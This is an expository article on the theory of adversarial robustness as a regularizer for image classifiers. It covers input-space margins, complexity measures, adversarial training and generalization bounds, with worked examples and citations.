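# Adversarial robustness as a regularizer: input-space margins, hypothesis classes and generalization bounds

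## What the claim says and the terms it uses

A classifier is adversarially robust if its answer stays the same when someone makes a small change to the input that is designed to cause an error. For example, an image classifier that labels a photograph "cat" is robust if no faint change to the pixels makes it answer "dog". The usual way to make a network robust is adversarial training, in which an algorithm alters the training images to raise the network's error and the network then learns from the altered images.

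Engineers want robustness mainly for security, but some theorists have argued that it also acts as a regularizer, which is anything that keeps a learning method from fitting its training data too closely. A classifier that must give the same label throughout a neighbourhood of every training example cannot have a boundary between two classes close to any of those examples. They argue that this rules out many of the functions the network could otherwise have learned, so training has less room to memorize accidental patterns in the data.

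### Classifiers, errors and the gap between them

A classifier is a function that assigns each input one of a fixed list of labels. A neural network computes a score for each class and assigns the label of the class with the highest score. The decision boundary is where the label changes. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) defines the boundary between two classes as the set of inputs at which their scores are equal.

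The word "margin" has two meanings here. The output margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest other score. If a cat picture gets 5.0 for "cat", 3.5 for "dog" and less for everything else, its output margin is 1.5. The instance-space margin is the distance in input space from the input to the nearest point of the decision boundary. Multiplying every score by ten makes the output margin ten times larger but doesn't change the instance-space margin, because the boundary stays in the same place.

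Training error is the share of training examples that the classifier gets wrong, and test error is the share it gets wrong on fresh examples from the same source. The generalization gap is the difference between the two. Researchers often replace error with a loss, a number that also reflects how confident the classifier was in each answer, and the gap in loss may not rise and fall with the gap in error.

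The hypothesis class is the set of functions from which training picks one, such as all the functions a network of a given design can compute as its weights vary. Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021), in *Deep learning*, describe the classical trade-off in choosing this class. A trained classifier can fall short of the best possible one through two kinds of error. Approximation error arises because even the best function in the class may be poor, and estimation error arises because training on a finite sample may pick the wrong function from the class. A richer class lowers approximation error and tends to raise estimation error. Loosely, regularization reduces variance (how much the result depends on the particular sample) but increases bias (a systematic deviation from the right answer).

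Minimizing the gap alone is a poor goal, because a useless classifier can have a gap of zero. CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten equally common classes, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. A classifier that answers "cat" every time is wrong on 90% of the images in both sets, so its gap is zero.

### Measuring how rich a class is

A network can compute far too many functions to count, so theorists measure how freely the class can fit arbitrary labels.

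The VC dimension of a hypothesis class is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. For example, the classifiers on the number line that answer "yes" above some threshold and "no" below it have VC dimension 1. They can give a single point either label, but they can never label the smaller of two points "yes" and the larger "no".

Rademacher complexity replaces the worst case with an average. Toss a fair coin for each of n inputs to get labels σᵢ of +1 or −1, find the function in the class that best matches (or best contradicts) the coins, and average over many rounds of tossing:

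Rₙ(F) = E sup over f in F of | (1/n) Σ σᵢ f(xᵢ) |

A class of ±1 classifiers has complexity 1 if it can reproduce every labelling of the inputs, and complexity close to 0 for large n if it contains only one function.

The covering number of a set is the smallest number of balls of a given radius needed to cover it. Covering a segment of length 1 takes five intervals of radius 0.1. With the same half-width, a unit square takes 25 small squares, and a unit cube in d dimensions takes 5^d small cubes. Theorists use covering numbers for both the input space and the set of functions, and both numbers can grow very rapidly with dimension.

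These measures matter because they limit the gap. In the form that von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, use, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of n training examples, every f in the class satisfies

test risk − training risk ≤ 2 Rₙ(loss class) + a √(2 log(2/δ) / n)

Risk means average loss, a is the largest value the loss can take, and the loss class contains, for each hypothesis, the function that maps an example to that hypothesis's loss on it. With 50,000 examples, δ = 0.01 and a loss between 0 and 1, the second term is only about 0.015, so the size of the bound depends mainly on the first term.

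For large networks, the first term is too large to be useful if it is computed over the whole class. Bartlett and colleagues report that Rademacher complexity is at most of the order of √(d log(n/d) / n), where d is the VC dimension. For the common networks with piecewise-linear units, d can reach roughly the number of weights times the number of layers. With millions of weights and 50,000 images, the bound allows a gap larger than 1, so every classifier satisfies it. Yet such networks often fit their training data almost perfectly and still predict well. This is why researchers study effective complexity, which is how well the functions still allowed after training imposes its restrictions can fit arbitrary labels. A robustness requirement may be one such restriction.

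### Adversarial examples and the ε-ball

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They used an optimization method to search for the smallest change to an image that would make a network assign it a label of their choice, and they found a hardly visible change that worked for every network and every sample they studied. Random noise was far less harmful. One network still classified about half of the handwritten digits correctly when they had so much noise that a person could hardly read them.

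Whether a change to an input counts as small depends on the norm, the rule for measuring the size of the change. The ℓ2 norm is the change's straight-line length. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number in the input. The ε-ball around an input is the set of all inputs within distance ε of it in the chosen norm.

The most familiar case is ℓ∞ with ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values apiece, which makes 3,072 values, each a whole number from 0 to 255. The ball contains every image made by changing each value by at most 8, and it is a cube in 3,072 dimensions. With values rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the centre of a face lies at ℓ2 distance 0.031 from the original image and a corner at 1.74, so a statement about one norm does not carry over to the other at the same ε.

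Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a reason for wanting a classifier to be constant on such a set. An 8-bit image discards everything finer than 1/255 of the brightness range, so the classifier should not react to changes smaller than that. A change of eight steps is much larger, and there the case for constancy depends on the judgement that a person would still see the same object.

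A classifier is ε-robust at x if it predicts the same label for every input in the ε-ball around x as it does for x. *Towards Understanding the Regularization of Adversarial Robustness on Neural Networks* (Wen, Li and Jia, 2020) uses essentially this definition. The predicted label doesn't have to be correct, so a classifier that always predicts "cat" is ε-robust everywhere for every ε.

### Adversarial training

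Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the goal as one formula. With θ for the network's weights, L for the loss and S for the set of allowed changes δ, it is

min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

In the inner maximization, an attacker looks for the point in the ball with the highest loss, and in the outer minimization, training looks for weights that make this worst loss small. The robust loss class is the loss class with the ordinary loss replaced by the worst loss over the ball, for every hypothesis and example. The robust gap is the generalization gap measured under attack.

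Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent. The attack starts at a random point in the ball. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input and moves each pixel value by a fixed step in the direction that would increase the loss. It then projects the result back into the ball by resetting any value more than ε from the original to the nearest limit, and repeats the gradient step and projection. For CIFAR-10 they trained with seven steps of size 2 and ε = 8, in units of 1/255. After each attack, an ordinary training step adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered images. This changes the network, so the next round needs fresh attacks.

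The attack gives only a lower estimate of the worst loss. To test this estimate, Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses were tightly clustered, with no outliers. A much worse point would therefore be hard to find by this method, but one could still exist. Their CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 87.3% of unaltered test images (its clean accuracy) and 45.8% of test images altered within the ball by a 20-step version of the attack (its robust accuracy). The network was therefore far from keeping the correct label throughout every ball, as theorems that assume exact robustness require.

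### Where the idea came from

Szegedy and colleagues, who named adversarial examples, also suggested that they could regularize a network. They kept a changing pool of these examples in the training set for a small network on MNIST (handwritten digits), which reached a test error below 1.2%. A network of that size reached 1.6% with weight decay alone (a penalty on large weights) and about 1.3% with dropout (switching off random units during training). But the gain appeared only when they perturbed the outputs of each layer and trained the layers above on the result, so this first success is weak evidence about the effect of perturbations within a ball in input space.

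Goodfellow and colleagues perturbed the input itself. Their fast gradient sign method takes a single step of size ε in a direction that increases the loss, and they trained on an equal mix of the losses on clean and altered inputs. They called the result "an effective regularizer". On MNIST, the error of a network that already used dropout fell from 0.94% to 0.84%, a difference of ten digits in a test set of 10,000. The comparison on a larger network, with 1,600 units per layer instead of 240, is more telling. Without adversarial training it overfitted slightly and had an error of 1.14%; with it, five runs averaged 0.782%. Those five runs also used a different rule for when to stop training, so some of the improvement may not come from the adversarial examples. Neither paper explained which functions the procedure removes.

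That picture comes from Wen and colleagues. They drew training examples of two classes, each at the centre of a ball, and a boundary that has to pass between the balls. A second boundary separates the examples just as well but cuts through some of the balls, and the robustness requirement would "weed out" such hypotheses. They also proved a theorem that bounds the gap using covering numbers and the smallest instance-space margin. The idea that wide margins help is older. It underlies support vector machines, which choose the separating plane furthest from the nearest examples. More recently, von Berg and colleagues studied class stability, the average instance-space margin over the data distribution. Under assumptions about the data, their bound on Rademacher complexity falls as class stability rises.

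### The argument in four premises

Laid out step by step, the argument runs as follows.

1. If a classifier gives a single label to the whole ε-ball around each training example, its decision boundary cannot enter any of the balls, so every training example has an instance-space margin of at least ε.
2. Requiring this margin removes hypotheses from the class and so lowers its effective complexity.
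3. Lower effective complexity gives a tighter generalization bound.
4. Adversarial training imposes the requirement on real networks and narrows their generalization gap.

The first premise is mostly geometry. The second combines two statements, that requiring a margin removes functions and that this lowers effective complexity, and the first can hold without the second. Requiring a margin can only remove functions, but those that remain may still fit almost any labels, in which case effective complexity has barely changed. Mądry and colleagues drew a picture that conflicts with the one in Wen and colleagues. In it, a straight line separates a set of points, but the balls around the points cross the line, and only a much more winding boundary separates the balls. In their experiments, small networks trained against a strong attack ended up predicting one fixed class, although ordinary training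 gave accurate classifiers.

The third premise needs a further argument, because the bound above holds for a class fixed before drawing the data, whereas the balls are centered on the training examples. Even a tighter bound rules out nothing if it is still above 1.

In real networks, Paiton and colleagues measured decision boundaries around 100 CIFAR-10 test images and found that adversarial training moved the boundaries further from the images and flattened them, as the argument requires. This does not establish that the generalization gap narrows. Test error equals training error plus the gap, so a narrower gap can also accompany higher test error. For example, a network with 12% training error and 14% test error has a smaller gap than one with 0% and 5%, but makes nearly three times as many mistakes on new data. Similarly, Wen and colleagues found that stronger adversarial training narrowed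 the gap in loss while test error rose.

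## From a fixed label in an ε-ball to a margin in input space

The first premise turns a condition on labels into a condition on distance. For example, Izza and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, fitted a linear classifier to five training points: 0, 0.3 and 0.4 with label 0, and 0.7 and 1 with label 1. The classifier predicts 1 when 0.932x − 0.647 is at least zero, so its decision boundary lies at about 0.695. It classifies all five points correctly, but the point 0.7 has an instance-space margin of only 0.005, and moving it to 0.69 changes the predicted label.

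### Why the two conditions coincide

A classifier is ε-robust at x exactly when its instance-space margin at x is at least ε, provided both use the same norm.

Suppose the classifier gives every input in the ε-ball around x the same label. If a boundary point b were closer to x than ε, a small enough ball around b would lie inside the ε-ball. That smaller ball would contain inputs with different labels, because b is on the boundary. This contradicts the assumption, so the margin is at least ε.

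Now suppose that the margin is at least ε, but some input x′ closer to x than ε has a different label. The label must change somewhere on the straight line from x to x′, at a boundary point no further from x than x′ is. This again contradicts the assumption about the margin, so every input closer to x than ε has the same label as x.

Wu and Yu (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness*, state that the length of the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction equals the distance to the decision boundary.

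The only unresolved case is an input at distance exactly ε, which may lie on the boundary and carry the other label. Wen and colleagues avoid this case because their definition lets the predicted class tie with another. The choice of norm matters more. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ2 margin of 1 guarantees an ℓ∞ margin of only 1/√3072, or about 0.018.

The proof also assumes that every point of the ball is a possible input. If only realistic photographs counted, a classifier could give every realistic photograph within ε of x the same label as x even though its decision boundary passed less than ε from x. Attacks on image classifiers usually search all pixel values in the ball, so the equivalence matches how researchers measure robustness.

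Premise 1 therefore nearly restates the definition. People go wrong when they read more into it by substituting a different margin, a larger set of points or a stronger kind of evidence.

### Margins in the scores, in the hidden layers and in the input

Besides the output margin and the instance-space margin, researchers use a hidden-layer margin. Each layer of a network turns its input into a list of numbers, the activations, which the remaining layers classify. The hidden-layer margin is the distance from an example's activations to the decision boundary in the space of activations. It is easy to compute at the last hidden layer because only a linear step remains. There, the distance to the boundary between two classes is the difference of their scores divided by the length of the difference of their weight vectors.

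Two ways of rescaling a network, neither of which changes any prediction, show how differently the three behave:

| Change to the network | Output margin | Last-hidden-layer margin | Instance-space margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply all scores by ten | ten times larger | unchanged | unchanged |
| Multiply the last hidden activations by ten and divide the final weights by ten | unchanged | ten times larger | unchanged |

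Training can easily drift along the first row. *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (2026) defines a network as homogeneous if multiplying every weight by a positive factor c multiplies the output by a fixed power of c. For a ten-layer network with ReLU units (which replace negative values with zero) and no constant terms, that power is ten. Doubling every weight therefore multiplies the scores by 1,024 without moving the decision boundary.

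### The Lipschitz bridge

To get from scores to distances, one has to know how fast the scores can change. Let y be the predicted class at x, assumed correct, and for every other class k let L_k be the Lipschitz constant of the difference f_y − f_k. Then

instance-space margin at x ≥ min over k of (f_y(x) − f_k(x)) / L_k

At the nearest boundary point, class y ties with some other class k, so the difference between their scores is zero. This difference can fall by at most L_k per unit of distance, so the boundary point must be at least (f_y(x) − f_k(x)) / L_k away. If a single constant L covers every class, the smallest of these bounds over k is the output margin divided by L.

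In the example on the number line, the score at 0.7 is about 0.0050 and the slope is 0.932. Their ratio, 0.0054, is the true distance because the bound is exact for a linear classifier with two classes. Multiplying the score by ten changes these values to 0.050 and 9.32 but leaves the ratio the same.

Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, proved a version for the ℓ2 norm that needs only one Lipschitz constant for the whole vector of scores. The margin is divided by √2 times that constant, since one score can fall while another rises. They also measured how loose the guarantee is. Nobody can compute the exact constant of a large network, so they used an upper limit obtained by combining the constants of the layers. In an ordinarily trained network, this limit was 39.9 times their estimate of the true constant. Using a constant for the neighbourhood of each example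 instead of the whole input space increased the guaranteed radius by a further factor of 1.13, which left a factor of 1.82 between that radius and the smallest perturbation that an attack found. The median guaranteed radius was 0.012, whereas the median successful perturbation was 0.97.

They then trained a network to have a large output margin relative to its Lipschitz constant, and the median guaranteed radius rose to 1.02. So the bound is loose mainly for networks trained without regard to it. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes the ideal case, in which a classifier's score equals the distance to the boundary and the guarantee is exact.

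The inequality holds in one direction only, so a small output margin is compatible with a large instance-space margin if the scores change slowly. Adversarial training seems to produce this combination. When Wen and colleagues trained a 56-layer network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with increasing ε, its output margins concentrated closer to zero. They describe this as examples concentrating around the decision boundary, which is accurate for the scores but misleading for distances in input space, where measurements by Paiton and colleagues suggest the opposite.

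The theorem of Wen and colleagues requires the opposite inequality, that a large instance-space margin implies a large output margin. They derive it from the smallest singular value of each weight matrix, which is the least that a layer can stretch a difference between two inputs. They also assume that the output margin falls steadily along the line from x to the boundary. If a layer maps some direction to zero, a long step in input space may leave the scores unchanged, so no such guarantee is possible.

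### Robust at the training examples or robust everywhere

If a classifier were ε-robust at every image, with ε = 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, it would have to give every image the same label. For example, we can turn a photograph of a cat into one of a dog by repeatedly moving each pixel value towards its target by at most 8 levels on the 0–255 scale. This takes at most 32 moves. Each move stays inside the ε-ball around the previous image, so the label never changes. More generally, a classifier that is ε-robust at every point of a connected region is constant on that region, because we can cut a path between any two of its points into steps shorter than ε.

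Izza and Marques-Silva prove a result of this kind for classifiers with real-valued inputs and conclude that efforts to certify robustness are futile. That conclusion is too strong here, since robustness can still be certified at particular inputs. But the result does affect the theorem in Wen and colleagues, because their definition, read literally, requires robustness at every point of the instance space. If that space is connected, only constant classifiers meet this requirement. The theorem is therefore nontrivial only if the data come in separate pieces, or if the requirement is read as applying near the training examples, as in their drawing.

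*Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) shows how to require robustness everywhere without this collapse. The classifier may abstain, but it must never give two inputs within ε of each other different labels other than "abstain". The classes are then separated by a band at least ε wide in which the classifier abstains.

They also prove that if a classifier is ε-robust at two points and gives them different labels, the points are more than 2ε apart. Otherwise their ε-balls would share a point, which would need both labels. With ε = 8/255, a classifier can be robust and correct on all training images only if every two images with different labels differ by more than 16/255 in some pixel value. Whether real images meet this condition has to be checked on the data.

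Robustness at the training examples alone is a much weaker condition. If one training point with label A lies at 0, another with label B lies at 10, and ε is 1, a robust classifier must predict A from −1 to 1 and B from 9 to 11. Between 1 and 9 it may switch labels once or many times, and both training points will still have a margin of at least 1.

High dimension leaves even more room outside the balls. An ℓ∞ ball with ε = 8/255 fills at most (16/255)^3072 of the cube of possible CIFAR-10 images, so 50,000 such balls fill less than one part in 10^3689. Volume exaggerates the point, since real images also occupy a tiny part of the cube. Still, the constraint fixes the label of a new image only if that image falls inside a training ball. For other images, the argument needs a further reason for the boundary to stay simple between the balls. The measurements by Paiton and colleagues offer some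 support, because they were taken around unseen test images. However, they used only correctly classified images, so they do not cover the images on which generalization failed.

### The smallest margin and the average margin

Robustness at every training example is a condition on the smallest margin. A classifier can have a large average margin and still fail this condition, and raising the smallest margin can lower the average. For the five points on the number line, a boundary at 0.695 gives a smallest margin of 0.005 and an average of 0.339. Moving the boundary to 0.55, midway between the two classes, raises the smallest margin to 0.15 and lowers the average to 0.31.

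Wu and Yu observed the same tension when they trained a linear classifier by gradient descent to tell handwritten zeros from ones. These digits are linearly separable, so in theory gradient descent approaches the boundary that maximizes the smallest margin. The smallest margin did rise throughout training, but the average margin dropped sharply in the first few passes over the data and kept falling even after the training error reached zero. They saw the same pattern in neural networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, where they could only estimate the margins.

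To counter this, they added a term to the training loss that rewards a large average margin. The term increases the margin at the last hidden layer while keeping the Lipschitz constant of the earlier layers near 1, so the hidden-layer margin becomes a lower bound on the instance-space margin. For a fully connected network on CIFAR-10, the average margin rose from 0.17 to 0.54 and clean accuracy fell from 54.0% to 50.4%. A convolutional network kept its clean accuracy of about 77%, and its accuracy under an ℓ2 attack with ε = 0.4 rose from 28.9% to 50.0%.

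Ordinary training can already increase the smallest margin, so an increase alone does not show that robust training has a distinct regularizing effect. The theorems of Wen and colleagues also use the smallest margin, while those of von Berg and colleagues use class stability, which is an average.

### Correct labels and guaranteed balls

Margins also depend on which label the classifier has to keep. A misclassified image can lie far from the boundary, and then its wrong label is very stable. Wu and Yu set the margin of such an example to minus its distance from the boundary. Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *MMA Training*, define the margin as the length of the shortest perturbation that produces an error, so an example that is already wrong has a margin of zero.

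Tsuzuku and colleagues point out that constant functions become optimal in their method when the required radius is extremely large, even though the method starts from correct labels. The margin restricts how a network fits its data only if the classifier keeps the correct label throughout each ball.

Proving that a ball contains no other label is different from failing to find one. *LiST* (2026) uses both kinds of evidence to bound true robust accuracy. The share of examples that are correct with a certified radius of at least ε is a lower bound, and the share that are still classified correctly under attack is an upper bound. For a single input, the distance to an adversarial example is likewise only an upper bound on the margin.

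An attack can fail for reasons unrelated to an example's distance from the decision boundary. In *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (2026), the fast gradient sign method was much less effective far from the training data, where the gradients had almost vanished. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, found classifiers on which one attack failed badly while another succeeded. They therefore proposed AutoAttack, which runs four attacks and counts an example as robust only if all four fail.

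### Enlarging the margin directly

Adversarial training uses the same ε for every example, regardless of its margin. Ding and colleagues showed that when the margin is larger than ε, the worst point in the ball is on the correct side of the boundary, and lowering the loss there raises a lower bound on the margin. When the margin is smaller than ε, the worst point is already past the boundary. Lowering the loss there raises only an upper bound on the margin, so the margin may still shrink.

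Their alternative, Max-Margin Adversarial training, chooses ε separately for each example:

1. For a correctly classified example, run projected gradient descent with the example's current ε to find a harmful direction.
2. Search along that direction for the point where the label changes. The distance to this point is the estimated margin and becomes the example's new ε.
3. If the margin is below a chosen maximum, adjust the weights to lower the loss at that point.

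The third step works because the point lies on the boundary, so lowering the loss there puts the point on the correct side and moves the boundary outwards. Ding and colleagues prove that a suitable step increases the margin if the shortest successful perturbation is unique. In practice the attack only approximates this perturbation. They also train on unaltered images, because the loss otherwise became so flat around the examples that the attack worked poorly.

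They tracked the ℓ2 margins of 500 CIFAR-10 training images. After adversarial training with a fixed ε of 2.5, 37.8% of the images had a margin below 0.05, compared with 20.4% after training with the new method and a maximum of 3.0. Robustness and margin are exactly equivalent, but adversarial training does not make the model robust at every training example.

With ℓ∞ attacks, the main advantage of Max-Margin Adversarial training was that it still trained well when the maximum perturbation size was large. With a maximum of 32/255, it reached 84.4% clean accuracy and 47.2% accuracy under attack at 8/255, close to the 85.1% and 46.5% of standard adversarial training at ε = 8/255. Standard adversarial training at ε = 24/255 reached only 10.9% clean accuracy, about the level of guessing. The accuracies under attack were measured with variants of a single type of attack, so they are upper limits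 on the true robust accuracy.

*Does simple trump complex?* (Brooks, Davel and Mouton, 2025) shows how far off such a limit can be. Brooks and colleagues compared two margin-maximizing methods on CIFAR-10 with a 16-layer network and an ℓ∞ ε of 8/255. The simpler method, by Elsayed and colleagues, estimates the margin as the score difference divided by the size of its gradient at the example, and penalizes examples whose estimate is too small. The more complex one, DyART, searches for the nearest boundary point, prioritizes the smallest margins and computes how each margin changes with the weights. Brooks and colleagues added parts of DyART to the simpler method one at a time.

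The best variant of the simpler method combined an initial period of ordinary training with a steeper penalty on small margins. It reached 49.3% accuracy under a strong version of projected gradient descent, but 0.13% under AutoAttack. DyART reached 33.5% and 33.2% under the same two attacks. Brooks and colleagues conclude that every variant of the simpler method improved robustness over ordinary training, but this holds only for the first attack. Under AutoAttack, the variants were about as vulnerable as the ordinary network.

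The Lipschitz bridge suggests an explanation. To save computation, the simpler method treats the gradient in the denominator as a constant when it updates the weights, so each update increases the output margin (the score difference) but does nothing to stop the gradient from growing with it. Large output margins can also make the gradient of the loss vanish, which hampers a gradient attack without moving the boundary. Brooks and colleagues did not test this mechanism, but they suspect that DyART owes its advantage to more accurate margin gradients. When they estimated the margin's size more accurately, by searching for the nearest boundary point, but left out the margin gradients, accuracy under AutoAttack stayed at zero. DyART's robustness came with lower clean accuracy, 72.8% against 89.2% for the ordinarily trained network.

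## Linear classifiers, where the argument goes through

A short formula gives the exact instance-space margin of a linear classifier, whereas for a large network we can only compute bounds. The proof linking margin to complexity is also simplest for linear classifiers, so they are the best case for the argument.

A linear classifier for two classes, labelled +1 and −1, computes a score w·x + b, where w·x is the sum of the input values, each multiplied by its weight, and b is a constant. The classifier predicts +1 if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative, so it classifies an input x with label y correctly when y(w·x + b) is positive.

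### The exact condition

An attacker who adds a perturbation δ to the input changes y(w·x + b) by y(w·δ). How far down the attacker can push it depends on the dual norm of w, written ‖w‖∗, which is the largest value that w·δ can take when δ has norm at most 1. With a perturbation of norm at most ε, the lowest value within reach is y(w·x + b) − ε‖w‖∗. The classifier therefore keeps the correct label on the whole ε-ball exactly when

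y(w·x + b) ≥ ε‖w‖∗

When the two sides are equal, the ball just touches the decision boundary. Dividing by ‖w‖∗ turns the left side into the instance-space margin. Guo and Zhang (2021), in *Recent Advances in Large Margin Learning*, give the ℓ2 version of this formula and think a similar formula for deep networks would be very hard to find, if one exists.

The ℓ2 norm is its own dual. The dual of the ℓ∞ norm is the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of the weights, because an ℓ∞ attacker can move every input value by ε in the harmful direction and collect ε|wᵢ| from each. Here are two classifiers that give the point (1, 1), with label +1, the same score:

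| Classifier | Score at (1, 1) | ‖w‖₂ | ‖w‖₁ | ℓ2 margin | ℓ∞ margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w = (3, 4), b = −2 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 1 | 0.71 |
| w = (5, 0), b = 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

With ε = 0.8, both classifiers are robust at (1, 1) in the ℓ2 norm. The first is not robust in the ℓ∞ norm, because its score is −0.6 at (0.2, 0.2), which is at ℓ∞ distance 0.8. For a given ℓ2 margin, the ℓ∞ margin is larger when a classifier puts its weight on few inputs. This effect is much larger in 3,072 dimensions. A classifier with equal weights on all inputs then has an ℓ∞ margin about 55 times smaller than its ℓ2 margin, while one that uses a single input has the same margin in both norms.

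Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten threes from sevens, and it misclassified 1.6% of unaltered images. When they moved every pixel by 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, in the direction that increased the classifier's loss, the error rate rose to 99%.

### A penalty inside the loss

Because the formula gives the worst point in the ball, adversarial training of a linear classifier needs no attack. It amounts to minimizing the average of

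loss( y(w·x + b) − ε‖w‖∗ )

Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, prove this for any convex, decreasing loss. The problem is then convex, so a solver can find the global optimum. Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues (2024) built faster solvers for it in *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training*.

For logistic regression under ℓ∞ perturbations, the loss on one example is log(1 + exp(−y(w·x + b) + ε‖w‖₁)). Goodfellow and colleagues published this formula in 2014 but mistakenly multiplied ε‖w‖₁ by y, so the term lowers the loss on examples with label −1 instead of raising it. *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (2018) traces the error to a label missing from their derivation.

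The formula resembles ℓ1 regularization, which adds a multiple of ‖w‖₁ to the training loss, but it puts the penalty inside the loss, so the effect depends on how well the classifier already does on each example. Suppose ε‖w‖₁ is 1. The perturbation raises the loss from 0.31 to 0.69 for an example with y(w·x + b) = 1, and from 0.00005 to 0.00012 for one with y(w·x + b) = 10. An ordinary ℓ1 penalty with coefficient ε would add 1 in both cases. With the hinge loss of support vector machines, max(0, 1 − y(w·x + b)), the penalty has no effect once y(w·x + b) reaches 1 + ε‖w‖₁.

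Adversarial training therefore does not keep the weights small. If every ε-ball already lies strictly on the correct side of the boundary, doubling w and b doubles every y(w·x + b) − ε‖w‖∗ and so lowers the loss. If no linear boundary achieves this, the penalty stays active, and Goodfellow and colleagues warn that adversarial training then worsens underfitting.

They saw the difference between the two penalties in practice, though in a nonlinear network. Adversarial training with ε = 0.25 worked well on handwritten digits, but an ℓ1 penalty on the first layer with a coefficient of only 0.0025 left the network stuck at more than 5% training error.

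### One budget for the whole training set

There is a different kind of perturbation for which robustness and ordinary regularization coincide exactly. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, gave the attacker a single budget c to divide among all the training examples, so that the norms of the perturbations add up to at most c. They proved that, if no linear classifier separates the training data, the worst-case sum of hinge losses is

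c‖w‖ + Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b))

This is the objective of the regularized support vector machine, in a form that uses the norm of w instead of its square. (The norm on the perturbations is the dual of the norm on w; for ℓ2 the two are the same.)

The proof assumes the data are not separable, so every classifier misclassifies at least one training example. That example lies on the sloping part of the hinge loss, where the loss rises by one unit for each unit the score falls. An attacker who uses the whole budget on it lowers its score by c‖w‖ and raises the total loss by the same amount. No other division of the budget raises the loss more, because the hinge loss never rises faster than this. If the data are separable, the attacker may have to use part of the budget to bring an example to the sloping part, so the formula gives only an upper bound on the worst case.

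The ε-ball is a much harsher condition because each example gets its own budget. With 1,000 examples and a budget of c for each, the total perturbation can reach 1,000c and the penalty 1,000c‖w‖. Xu and colleagues call such per-example sets overly conservative because the sets allow the worst disturbance to hit all examples at once. They also cite evidence that the regularized classifier often does better than the per-example classifier when the disturbance is neutral noise.

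This theorem proves that the standard regularizer protects against some perturbations. It is sometimes read as proof that adversarial robustness is regularization, but it gives no guarantee for any particular example. Since the data are not separable, the resulting classifier gets at least one example wrong even without perturbation.

### How a margin limits the VC dimension

Linear classifiers in d dimensions have VC dimension d + 1. A margin can lower this, and the usual proof uses gap-tolerant classifiers, which Burges described in a 1998 tutorial on support vector machines. A gap-tolerant classifier consists of a ball and two parallel planes. It labels points inside the ball +1 or −1 depending on which side of the gap they are on. It gives no label to points between the planes or outside the ball, and these points never count as errors.

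The gap makes it harder to produce every labelling. In a disc of radius 1 in the plane, three points can take all eight labellings if they sit at the corners of an equilateral triangle on the rim. The hardest labellings separate one corner from the other two, and because the triangle is 1.5 high, a gap wider than 1.5 does not fit between them. Two points at opposite ends of a diameter allow a gap of up to 2. Burges therefore finds that the family can label three points in every way if the gap is at most 1.5, two points if it is between 1.5 and 2, and only one beyond that.

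In general, let R be the radius of the ball and γ the margin, meaning half the width of the gap. With R²/γ² rounded up to a whole number, the VC dimension is at most

min(R²/γ², d) + 1

For R = 1, γ = 0.1 and d = 3,072, this gives 101 instead of 3,073. The bound no longer depends on dimension, and a larger margin gives a smaller class in the sense the argument needs. The result matters most when d is infinite. A support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel is a linear classifier in an infinite-dimensional feature space. Burges proves that its VC dimension is infinite without restrictions on the data or the margin, yet such machines often predict very well.

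The bound improves on d + 1 only if γ is larger than R/√d. Robustness to ℓ∞ perturbations of size ε = 8/255 guarantees an ℓ2 margin of only 0.031. For this margin to lower the VC bound in 3,072 dimensions, all the images would have to fit in an ℓ2 ball of radius 1.74, which is the distance from the centre of a single ε-ball to one of its corners. The set of all possible images has a radius of 27.7, for which R²/γ² is about 780,000. So the usual ℓ∞ constraint on CIFAR-10 does not reduce this measure of complexity, even for linear classifiers. A bound suited to the ℓ∞ norm would have to use the ℓ1 norm of the weights instead.

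### A margin known only after training

A VC bound requires a class fixed in advance, but the set of linear classifiers with a margin of 0.1 on the training points depends on those points. It is therefore not valid to train a classifier, measure a margin of 0.1 and use 101 as the VC dimension in the bound. Burges notes that the original argument for support vector machines had this flaw.

Nobody knows γ in advance, but structural risk minimization deals with this. Before seeing the data, one fixes a nested sequence of classes, each allowing smaller margins than the one before. After training, one uses the bound for the smallest class that contains the trained classifier. All the bounds have to hold at once, so each gets a share of the permitted failure probability δ. In *Robustness and Generalization*, Xu and Mannor (2010) face the same difficulty with a different kind of bound and give the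 K-th case δ/(K(K+1)), so that the shares add up to δ. This adds a term ln(K(K+1)) to the bound, which is about 9.2 for K = 100 and hardly matters when divided by 50,000 examples.

The class also depends on the sample, even for a fixed γ. Gap-tolerant classifiers avoid this problem because the ball and the gap are part of each classifier's definition, so the family is fixed before the data are seen. But they count every test point in the gap as correct, whereas a real support vector machine has to label those points. Burges points out that if one gives them all the same label, or counts them all as errors, the VC dimension exceeds the bound.

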